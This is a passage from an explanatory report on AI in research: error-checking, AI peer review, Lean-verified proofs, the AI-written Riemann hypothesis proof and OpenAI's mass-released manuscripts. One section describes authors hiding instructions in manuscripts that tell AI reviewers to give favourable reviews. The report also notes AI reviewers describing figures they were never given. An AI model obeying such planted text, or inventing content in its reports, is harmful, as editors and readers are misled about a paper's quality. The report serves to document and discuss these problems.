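The 95% confidence interval for major errors runs from 4.4% to 8.0% in the earlier papers and from 0.4% to 5.2% in the later ones. At the earlier rate, the later group would have contained about eight papers with major errors instead of two. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about a 3% chance of a difference this unlikely if the true rate had stayed the same. The increase in papers with no counterexample is much more certain, at 25 percentage points, plus or minus about nine.

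The rest of the table fits Gehrunger's main explanation, that some authors now check their drafts with AI first. The share of papers with major errors fell by three quarters, the share with minor errors by almost half, and the share with edge cases by about a fifth. These authors would presumably repair a false theorem but might leave a harmless technicality alone.

His other explanation, that models may miss more errors in AI-written arguments, could account for part of the fall but probably not all of it. Authors acknowledged AI use in over a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months. Suppose AI wrote 30% of the later papers and the search missed every major error in them. At the earlier rate, the other 96 papers would still have contained five or six major errors. For this explanation to account for the whole fall, many more authors must have used AI than said so, or chance must have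 played a part.

A third possibility is that AI-written papers contain fewer false theorems. The MathArena team could test this by comparing papers that declare AI use with papers that declare no AI use. Planting the same errors in both kinds of paper would show more directly whether errors are harder to find in AI-written papers.

The search looks for counterexamples only to a paper's main theorems, so it can't detect a broken proof of a true theorem. It might therefore have missed Ben's false lemma, because the main theorem in that paper could still be true. Checking the proof by machine would expose the error.

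### How one mathematician checked his own paper

Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, the mathematician who wrote about errors that survive in folklore, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five of them. He checked each one and found that all five were real, including some theorems that had counterexamples. This result is encouraging, but if only 55% of such flags were correct, all five would still be correct about one time in 20. Castillo-Ramirez also says that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

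One of the papers was his own, from 2023. It studies the functions from a finite set to itself that respect a group of symmetries of the set, and how many of these functions are needed to generate the rest. The proof depends on each function's kernel, which records which points the function sends to the same place.

A small example shows why kernels need care, though it is not the error in the paper. Suppose a symmetry of four points swaps *a* with *a′* and *b* with *b′*. A function that respects the symmetry and fixes *b* and *b′* can send *a* to *b*, and it must then send *a′* to *b′*. Another such function sends *a* to *b′* and *a′* to *b*. The first merges *a* with *b* and the second merges *a* with *b′*, so they have different kernels, and a proof that described only the first would miss a case.

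Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether a calculation in the paper's last section was right, so he used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check the paper. His co-author had already told him that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed some of the kernels, and the model independently found the same error. Its output also suggested that the theorem still held with the correct description. Castillo-Ramirez then described the error publicly under his own name.

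Somebody still has to write out the corrected argument, since "seems to hold" is not a proof. The journal also has to attach a notice to the article, because readers who find the article there have no reason to look for a blog post about it. Castillo-Ramirez would like every paper to have a linked public record of reported mistakes, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. He also suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objections.

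### Checking data and code

For an empirical paper, the checker also needs the data and code. It lists faults in the code or places where a recalculated number differs from the published one. Confirming them requires someone who knows how the researchers collected the data and why they analysed it as they did.

The need for such checks is well established. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a study published in *Nature*, independent researchers re-examined 110 articles from leading journals. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) reports that they found substantive coding errors in 26 of the articles (24%), including duplicate observations and miscoded treatment variables. Yet 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible, meaning that running the original code on the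 original data gave the published results. Rerunning the code can't rule out coding errors, because faulty code produces the same wrong result each time.

Singh and colleagues at the World Bank turned their team's checklists for human reviewers into instructions for an AI agent. The agent reads a project's code and documentation and runs more than 60 checks, but does not open the data or run the code. It reports where each problem is, how serious it is and whether the agent could fix it. The researcher then chooses which changes to allow, and still makes decisions such as which people belong in the sample. In a test on a small artificial project with three serious errors, the agent found all three. This shows that the agent works as designed, but not how well it would do on a real project.

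Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) checked published work on a much larger scale. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, they ran an AI system on the data and code of 4,452 economics articles. For 3,460 of these (78%), the system flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices. A discrepancy can be trivial or the system's own mistake, so the 78% is not an error rate comparable to the 26 in 110.

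Another project used AI to audit 138 papers by, or connected with, the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Two models examined each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute every problem they reported and discarded the ones it refuted. Cowen (2026) reports in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* that the project listed 2,035 problems and rated 147 serious enough to change a headline number.

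AI carried out every step of that procedure, including the confirmation. The third agent probably removed some false alarms, but it may share blind spots with the first two. The 147 serious findings remain allegations about the work of named people until economists who know the data have checked them. At two hours each, checking them would take almost 300 hours, and checking all 2,035 findings would take about 4,000. Whoever publishes such a list should therefore have people check at least the serious findings before publishing it.

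### Who answers for an AI-written review

Rules for reviewers follow the same principle as those for authors. ICML 2026 told its reviewers that they were "fully responsible for the entire content of their reviews", whatever tools they used, and threatened disciplinary action over anything a model had invented. The conference had two policies, one of which prohibited language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

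Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of the papers. The organisers randomly assigned the ban to one in ten of the papers whose authors allowed either policy. Kim and colleagues compared these 1,686 papers with the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers assigned to the ban and 26.5% of the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

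This experiment compares two policies and cannot show how AI use affects reviews, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use. Many blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

The organisers enforced the ban by hiding markers in the papers, which left traces in a review if the reviewer had given the paper to a language model. Such traces are much stronger evidence than results from a detector that analyses style. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among some 53,000 reviews at about one in 10,000, and people checked every case. They caught 398 reviewers who were also authors, and rejected 497 of their submissions without further review. But the markers flagged only 1.5% of the reviews under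 the ban, so most reviewers who broke it were probably not caught.

Journals would find this penalty hard to copy. ICML required many authors to review, so it could reject the papers of reviewers who broke the rules. A journal's referee is usually a volunteer with no paper under consideration there. The journal can stop inviting that referee, who may not see this as a penalty.

Some referees object to the markers on principle. NeurIPS used a similar method, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer as saying that a trap that "presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". But without some test, a conference depends on reviewers to report themselves. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, the maker of the detection software, which classified 21% of the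 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, against the conference's policy.

Conferences have also tried using AI openly. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper in its main track one clearly labelled AI review in 2026. At ICLR 2025, reviewers received automated comments on their reviews, and 27% of these reviewers made revisions. Kim and colleagues report that readers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative. In both cases, editors and authors could tell which text a person had written and whom to ask about it.

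### Recommendations that change with the model and the wording

A recommendation to accept or reject a paper depends heavily on which model reviews it, while a confirmed error is an error whichever model found it. In a study summarised by Torres (2026) in *No. 032*, four models reviewed 200 papers already published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, and another did so for all of them. When the researchers planted one flaw in each paper, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

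These papers had already passed review, though some may still have deserved major revision. But a model that recommends major revision for every paper doesn't help the editor choose between them. If a referee had secretly used that model, the author would have had a much worse chance of acceptance than if the referee had used another.

The wording of the request also affects the verdict. In an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim, four models again reviewed 200 published papers. The researchers then added one sentence saying that the authors had already revised the manuscript once. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 034* that the share of papers the models would accept rose from 4% to 18%. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it rose from 15.5% to 68.5%. The papers themselves had not changed. A human referee might also be kinder to a revised paper, but would normally look at what the revision had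 changed.

Le Guellec and Kim conclude that reviewers must be accountable for the experiments they request, and that a language model cannot be accountable. An extra experiment can take a laboratory months. If the laboratory asks why the experiment is needed, a reviewer who copied the request from a model may be unable to explain. A mathematics reviewer who copied a request for a more general theorem may have the same problem.

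Models may be better at judging whether a paper is correct than whether it matters. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings of finance papers with whether the papers were later published in the top three journals. The ratings for correctness and exposition helped predict publication, while those for originality and significance added nothing to the prediction. GPT-4o is now an old model and publication is an imperfect measure of quality, but the result supports using AI to look for errors and leaving publication recommendations to people.

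AI-generated error reports need checking against the paper. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that the researchers had not supplied. A referee who signs such a report is vouching for invented descriptions.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers by adding text to their manuscripts that human readers are unlikely to notice but that tells a language model to review the paper favourably. Such instructions have remained in published articles, according to the headline of Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026).

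Taylor & Francis retracted one of these articles, from the journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The article's five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they had inserted the instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher said the article had breached its editorial policies.

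The hidden text shows that the authors tried to corrupt the review and that the journal failed to notice before publication. It does not prove that a referee used AI or that the instructions worked. The authors are responsible for the attempt. A referee who let a model write the report would share responsibility for any effect the instructions had, since they cannot influence someone who reads the paper without AI.

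South Korea has adopted guidelines that ban hidden prompts and restrict AI use, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Journals can also screen files for concealed text before sending them to referees. Referees are less exposed to hidden prompts if they use AI only to find suspicious steps and form their own opinion of the paper. A hidden prompt might still make the model leave out an error, but the referee would write the recommendation.

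## What machine-checked proofs settle and what they leave open

Human referees and AI reviewers can both overlook a false step. A proof checker such as Lean is far more reliable because it verifies every step, but it can only check proofs of statements written in its own formal language. If the formal statement differs from the theorem in the paper, Lean cannot detect the difference, which is called a specification gap.

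### How Lean checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The idea is about a hundred years old. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article written strictly in this form.

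Lean makes machine-checked proofs practical because software fills in the small steps. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that his main reason for using Lean is its library, Mathlib. Mathlib contains many definitions and proved theorems, so an author rarely has to start from nothing.

The following example adapts one from Lean's website. It has a definition and a theorem, and leaves out the proof:

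```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d, 2 ≤ d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem has_prime_factor (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ n) :
  ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

A whole number *p* is prime if it is at least 2 and no number from 2 to *p* − 1 divides it. The theorem is that every whole number from 2 upwards has a prime factor.

To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or an AI model writes instructions, such as "treat the prime and non-prime cases separately". Lean turns these into a proof term, a complete record of the argument. For the simple theorem "if P and Q, then Q and P", the proof term is `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. It takes a proof `h` of "P and Q" and returns its two parts in reverse order.

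A small program called the kernel then checks that the term proves exactly the given statement. The kernel rejects a faulty term whoever wrote it, so it does not matter how anyone found the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) applies this point to language models, which can keep proposing proofs, often wrong ones, without anyone needing to trust them.

Most Lean proofs start from three standard axioms. The first treats two statements that imply each other as equal. The second lets mathematicians group related objects and treat each group as a single object. The third lets them choose an element from any nonempty collection. Authors can also add their own axioms, including one that asserts the theorem they want, or write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so both shortcuts are easy to find.

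### When a definition is wrong

Testing whether a number is prime only requires trying divisors up to its square root. An author using this fact might replace `d < p` in the definition with `d * d < p`, when the correct condition is `d * d ≤ p`. With this mistake, 4 counts as prime, because the only divisor that matters is 2, and 2 × 2 is not less than 4. The squares of all other primes, such as 9 and 25, also count as prime.

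The theorem about prime factors is still true under the faulty definition, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Its wording is unchanged, but it now means that every number from 2 upwards is divisible by a prime or by the square of a prime, which is a weaker result.

Lean catches some mistakes of this kind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

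People tend to notice a faulty definition when it makes a theorem false, but not when it makes the theorem weaker. Even a definition that makes the statement false can go unnoticed when someone is trying to disprove a conjecture. For example, a model given Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's theorem could correctly "refute" it in one line.

### What a reader still has to inspect

| What to inspect | What can go wrong | How to check it |
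|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | It omits a case, adds an assumption or covers only a lemma | Someone who knows both the subject and Lean reads it |
| The definitions behind it | A familiar name has an unfamiliar meaning | Someone reads them and tries them on known examples |
| The axioms | The author assumed something unproved | Lean lists them |
| The proof | It does not compile, or it exploits a bug in the checker | Several independent kernels recheck it |
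| The match with the prose | The paper claims more than the code proves, or argues differently | Someone compares the two |

The formal statement of a famous problem in a well-developed field may take a few lines, but other statements take serious work to read. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

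He considers the proof the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. If the definitions had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But the proof would not reveal an overly broad definition of one of the listed groups, because that error would make the theorem easier to prove.

The Lean code that accompanies a paper may not cover its main theorem, as with about 38 of the 290 formalised results in OpenAI's October release. Even when the statements match, the formal proof may follow a different route from the written one, so Lean can confirm the theorem while the written proof contains a mistake. Readers who want to reuse a method from the paper need the written proof to be right too.

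### Tools for comparing statements

An AI-written library may contain thousands of files, any of which could redefine a familiar term. The community's main protection is a tool called Comparator. Somebody first writes a challenge file, which states the theorem, imports only Mathlib and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted library proves the same statement, with the same definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. It also rechecks the proof with kernels.

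Readers then need to study only the challenge file. Comparator would report a mismatch if that file defined a prime correctly and the submission used the faulty definition, but it would not detect the error if the challenge file contained the faulty definition too.

AGMAI asks AI labs to provide each formalised result with a challenge file and a machine-readable description of the formalisation. If a lab cannot formalise everything without a long delay, it should state clearly what remains. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics, because people who do not use Lean find it hard to tell whether a repository proves what its owner claims. *ProofVMM* (2026) proposes a maturity model for auditing Lean proofs.

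Authors can also describe the gaps themselves. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), which AI systems largely wrote, identifies which cited results have formal proofs and which the Lean code takes as hypotheses. Its repository lists the places where the formal statements differ from the text, such as explicit constants where the paper uses approximate notation. The human author checked the main definitions and statements.

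### A theorem with division and a proof without it

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI posted a 111-page preprint on how fast a computer can multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly like *n* to some power, and the smallest possible power is called the matrix multiplication exponent. The method taught in schools has exponent 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81, and many researchers came to believe the true value was 2.

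OpenAI had already found a method with exponent 9/4, which Shpilka (2026) explained in October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November preprint adds that no method can have a smaller exponent. For very large tables, doubling the size therefore multiplies the work by at least about 4.8, compared with 4 if the exponent had been 2.

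Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the preprint came with a "partial machine-checked proof". Torres (2026) points out in *No. 036* that the Lean code covers only circuits (fixed sequences of arithmetic operations) that add, subtract and multiply, while the theorem in the paper also allows division. Division might in principle save work, so the Lean proof alone does not rule out a faster method that uses it.

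Strassen published an argument in 1973 that rules it out. The argument applies to any circuit that multiplies matrices using division. Over an infinite number system, such as the rational numbers, some choice of inputs ensures that the circuit never divides by zero. If each input is written as its difference from that choice, every intermediate value *u* splits into a constant part *u*₀, a linear part *u*₁, a quadratic part *u*₂ and higher-order parts.

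Every entry of the product matrix is a sum of terms in which one input is multiplied by another, so it is quadratic. The higher parts cannot affect it, and the new circuit can ignore them. For a multiplication *uv*, the quadratic part is

$$(uv)_2 = u_0v_2 + u_1v_1 + u_2v_0.$$

For a division *w* = *u*/*v*, the same rule applied to *u* = *wv* gives

$$w_2 = \frac{u_2 - w_0v_2 - w_1v_1}{v_0}.$$

The only division left is by *v*₀, a fixed nonzero number, so the circuit's designer can compute 1/*v*₀ in advance and multiply by it. The linear parts work the same way. Each operation in the old circuit becomes at most eight operations in the new one, none of them a division.

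Removing division from a circuit multiplies the number of operations by at most eight, which does not change the exponent. If a circuit with division needed only about *n*^2.2 operations, one without it would need at most eight times as many. For large *n*, that is still fewer than *n*^2.25, the minimum growth rate established by OpenAI's Lean theorem. Strassen's argument therefore extends the theorem's bound to circuits with division over infinite number systems.

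Finite number systems, which are common in computer science, may contain no suitable choice of inputs. In that case, one can run the same circuit over a larger, infinite system and remove the divisions there. This works if the circuit's formulas are algebraically identical to matrix multiplication. A circuit that only gives the right answers on the finite system's inputs would need a separate argument.

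The theorem is therefore much better supported than the phrase "specification gap" might suggest. But Lean has not checked Strassen's argument, which a reader has to supply or look up. OpenAI could formalise that argument or state which part of the theorem the code covers, but it does not appear to have done either by 5 December. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), updated that day, still refers to the version of 24 November, whose description file lists its status as "unchecked".

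The auditors found a similar gap elsewhere in the preprint. On the way to its main result, OpenAI's model proved that testing a list for repeated items takes more than a constant number of steps per item. The Lean version covers a special kind of network but not the ordinary Boolean circuits that computer scientists usually study. Go Check Yourself gives a Lean proof that translates one into the other, assuming OpenAI's hardness result. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at the company had noticed the result's significance until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

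### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no such gap, because other people had formally stated the hypothesis before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added the zeta function and the hypothesis to Mathlib. In plain language, the formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

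The current formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so the formal zeta function has an arbitrary value there. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Loeffler and Stoll showed that it was about −0.98.

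Levent Alpöge's Lean code had 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day, using four criteria that Buzzard had published eight days earlier: the statement was correct, the library compiled, the code proved that statement, and the proof was valid. Two tools compared the theorem with a challenge file, and dozens of people reported compiling the code.

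Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem and four related ones depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A kernel written independently in another programming language accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and a second checker took just over three minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports the same result from separate checks at the University of Waterloo.

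None of these people had to understand the proof, and at that point nobody fully did. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the same day, another mathematician released a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026) writes in *No. 035* that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo's draft was far easier to read than Alpöge's code but much less trustworthy.

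On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it the next day. He also posted a longer edition, at 300,000 lines, that was meant to be easier to read.

Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical language. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so it is incomplete as a prose proof, even though the theorem is certain.

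The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed on 24 November that volunteers finish this work together. Their G.R.H. Polymath project takes its initials from the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also proves for a family of related functions. Torres lists its four goals: to coordinate the people checking and simplifying the code, write a version that mathematicians can follow, work out how the argument relates to earlier papers and explore its new ideas. Fukui calls the gap between certifying a theorem and understanding it an "understanding debt", because nobody can apply a method to the next problem without knowing why it works.

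### DeMillo and Lipton's case against checked proofs

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read, criticised, simplified, taught and used its proof, not because somebody could derive it formally. Researchers at the time hoped to prove mathematically that computer programs were correct. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought this would fail because nobody would want to read or discuss such long, tedious proofs.

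DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to AI. They object to machine-checked proofs on three grounds.

The first problem left open is specification, or whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI models to make similar mistakes when they translate a conjecture into Lean, and to produce valid proofs of the wrong theorem.

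They call the second problem regress, because every checker needs a checker. Trusting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that a compiler can secretly corrupt the programs it builds, even if their source code looks harmless. DeMillo and Lipton report that Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and that an independent checker also missed the error. Anything can be derived from one false theorem, so a flaw in a shared library could spread to everything built on it.

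Their last objection is that even a perfect proof is of little use if nobody can read it, because mathematicians value proofs for techniques they can adapt to other problems. All they can learn from an unreadable proof is whether it has been verified.

### How well the objections hold up

The specification objection is correct, but Euler's formula is a poor example of it. If an author formalised the formula with a definition of a polyhedron that included picture frames, the statement would be false and Lean would reject every attempted proof. Lean would not catch a definition so narrow that it allowed only cubes, because the formula would then be true and easy to prove, though almost useless.

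DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for interesting theorems, checkers will keep reporting failure and leave mathematicians "in the dark". Fukui's experience suggests otherwise. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer thought the proof was probably wrong, did not look for the error, and advised him to formalise it. He did so with AI agents, but could not complete one step until he wrote down a separate claim that his manuscript had never proved.

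The manuscript confused not being the square of another polynomial with never taking a square value. The expression *t*² + 1 has the first property but not the second, since it equals 1 when *t* is 0. Anyone who wants to repair the proof can now start from that one missing claim instead of reading 60 pages.

Formalisation has also exposed a problem in work that mathematicians had long accepted. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for one of the theorems behind the classification, and they avoided it by taking another route. About a hundred mathematicians had produced the original proof of the classification over several decades, but reading and using it had not led mathematicians to repair the issue.

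DeMillo and Lipton's regress argument counts too many things that must be trusted. Nobody has to trust the language model or the software that turned its ideas into Lean, because the kernel checks the output. The regress argument does apply to the kernel. Running several kernels helps, but the Collatz episode shows that two of them can miss the same error. The Lean and Mathlib communities had a better safeguard for the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. These two also ran on an exported data file, so malicious code in the original library could not interfere.

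Accepting a machine-checked proof still requires some trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself. A reader who relies on a journal's referee is in the same position, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check.

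That also limits the damage from a bug. If somebody finds a flaw in a kernel, its developers can fix it and run the old proofs again, and even 17 million lines take less than an hour on suitable hardware. Nobody could referee the whole mathematical literature again. Faulty definitions are a greater danger to a shared library because rerunning the proofs would not reveal them.

The utility objection has the most support among mathematicians. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, defining a proof as something people can share and understand. By their definition, Alpöge's code is not a proof. This dispute is about the word "proof" and does not affect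 the truth of the Riemann hypothesis.

An unreadable proof can still be useful. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that a fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without reading Alpöge's code. Mathematicians also began discussing, shortening and explaining the proof within days. Fukui concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is a social process but wrong about when that process would happen. For this theorem, most of it is taking place after certification.

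Supporters of Lean share some of the worry about volume. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. Their position fits the evidence better than DeMillo and Lipton's blanket rejection, since most of the failures described here come from unread statements and definitions, which are easier to overlook when there are thousands.

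### What the author still has to do

Fukui divides refereeing into five jobs: judging whether a proof is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. He thinks a proof checker does the first completely, the second partly, and the others not at all. An author's duties divide in much the same way.

| Author's duty | Does a checked proof meet it? | The Riemann hypothesis by early December 2026 |
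|---|---|---|
| Make sure the result is correct | Yes, for the formal statement | Met |
| State accurately what the proof covers | No, but Comparator helps | Met, because the statement is Mathlib's own |
| Explain the argument | No | Not yet; volunteers are working on it |
| Credit the sources of ideas | No | Partly; Alpöge promises fuller thanks in a proper write-up |
| Disclose the use of AI | No | Met in Alpöge's note |
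| Correct mistakes after release | No, though fewer should need correcting | No error found in the statement or proof |

Careless AI use threatens the first duty most. If Ana and Chen had asked Ben for a Lean proof of his lemma, they would have found the problem before posting the paper, because the lemma was false and no model could have produced a proof. But if the lemma had been true, Ben could have supplied a valid Lean proof and still been unable to answer any questions about it.

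Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, writes that mathematicians also expect anyone who proves a theorem to explain what they did and which steps are new. If earlier papers explained an important idea badly, the author should explain it better. Lean records which earlier theorems a proof uses, but not who first thought of the strategy. A dated file can at most help to show who had a finished proof first.

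Formal proofs also need maintenance, unlike printed ones. Alpöge's library uses Lean version 4.33.1. When Sutherland tried the checkers supplied with version 4.36.0, two did not support one of the proof's constructions and a third could not read the older core library. Other versions of the checkers worked, but somebody had to find them. Readers in 20 years will need a copy of the proof that still runs, or a person who knows how to update it.

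DeMillo and Lipton suggest that an AI lab choose one important theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. This would test whether anyone can answer for the proof, which Lean does not check. Acceptance would not certify the proof, because the society accepts all reasonable abstracts. Alpöge probably could not have passed this test on the day he released his code, but he wrote that he intends to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly.

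## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and their correction

OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model on 6 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge released his proof. More than half came without a machine-checked proof, so readers had no quick way to tell whether those were correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Volunteers have since done much of the checking and rewriting, and mathematicians disagree about who should have done that work.

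### From 4,000 problems to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that most of these problems got a single prompt each. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. A family can contain several proofs or consequences, so there are about twice as many manuscripts as problems on which the model made progress.

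*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. OpenAI listed about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases. In 78 cases the result was a counterexample. One 199-page manuscript proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis was still open at the time, and nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

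The company posted everything in its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share files. Under arXiv's new monthly cap, one person would have needed 30 years to submit 722 papers.

OpenAI warned readers that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes this warning above a list of 188 of the papers, mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics. The list has a badge for each family of papers with Lean code, but a badge does not guarantee that Lean has checked every paper in the family.

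### The sign error and the change log

OpenAI announced the withdrawals in a public change log in the repository. The cause was a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse), which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the withdrawn papers, on a case of the Hodge conjecture, was dated 18 September, so the error had presumably gone unnoticed inside OpenAI for more than two weeks.

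金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that the log also covers revisions to 14 other manuscripts. OpenAI repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an out-of-date citation. It attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it could not fix. They called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts.

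OpenAI corrected these papers much faster than a journal would have, and it explained which steps failed. But the 14 revisions differ greatly in importance. Someone who has already used a theorem needs to know if its statement has changed, whereas an updated citation rarely affects a proof.

OpenAI also controls the record of changes to the manuscripts. GitHub normally preserves earlier versions of a file, but a repository's owner can rewrite its history or delete the whole repository, which an arXiv author cannot do with a posted paper.

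The repository still contained 719 manuscripts in mid-October, so OpenAI had withdrawn no more in the previous nine days. Huiberts wrote on 12 October that the work contained errors serious enough for retraction and that OpenAI had omitted code it had promised. The errors she described may be in the papers OpenAI had already withdrawn.

### How an error travels through linked papers

The first diagram shows the three withdrawn papers, and the second shows three still in the repository when Leech and colleagues examined it. Each arrow points from a paper to one that relies on it.

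```
Withdrawn on 7 October

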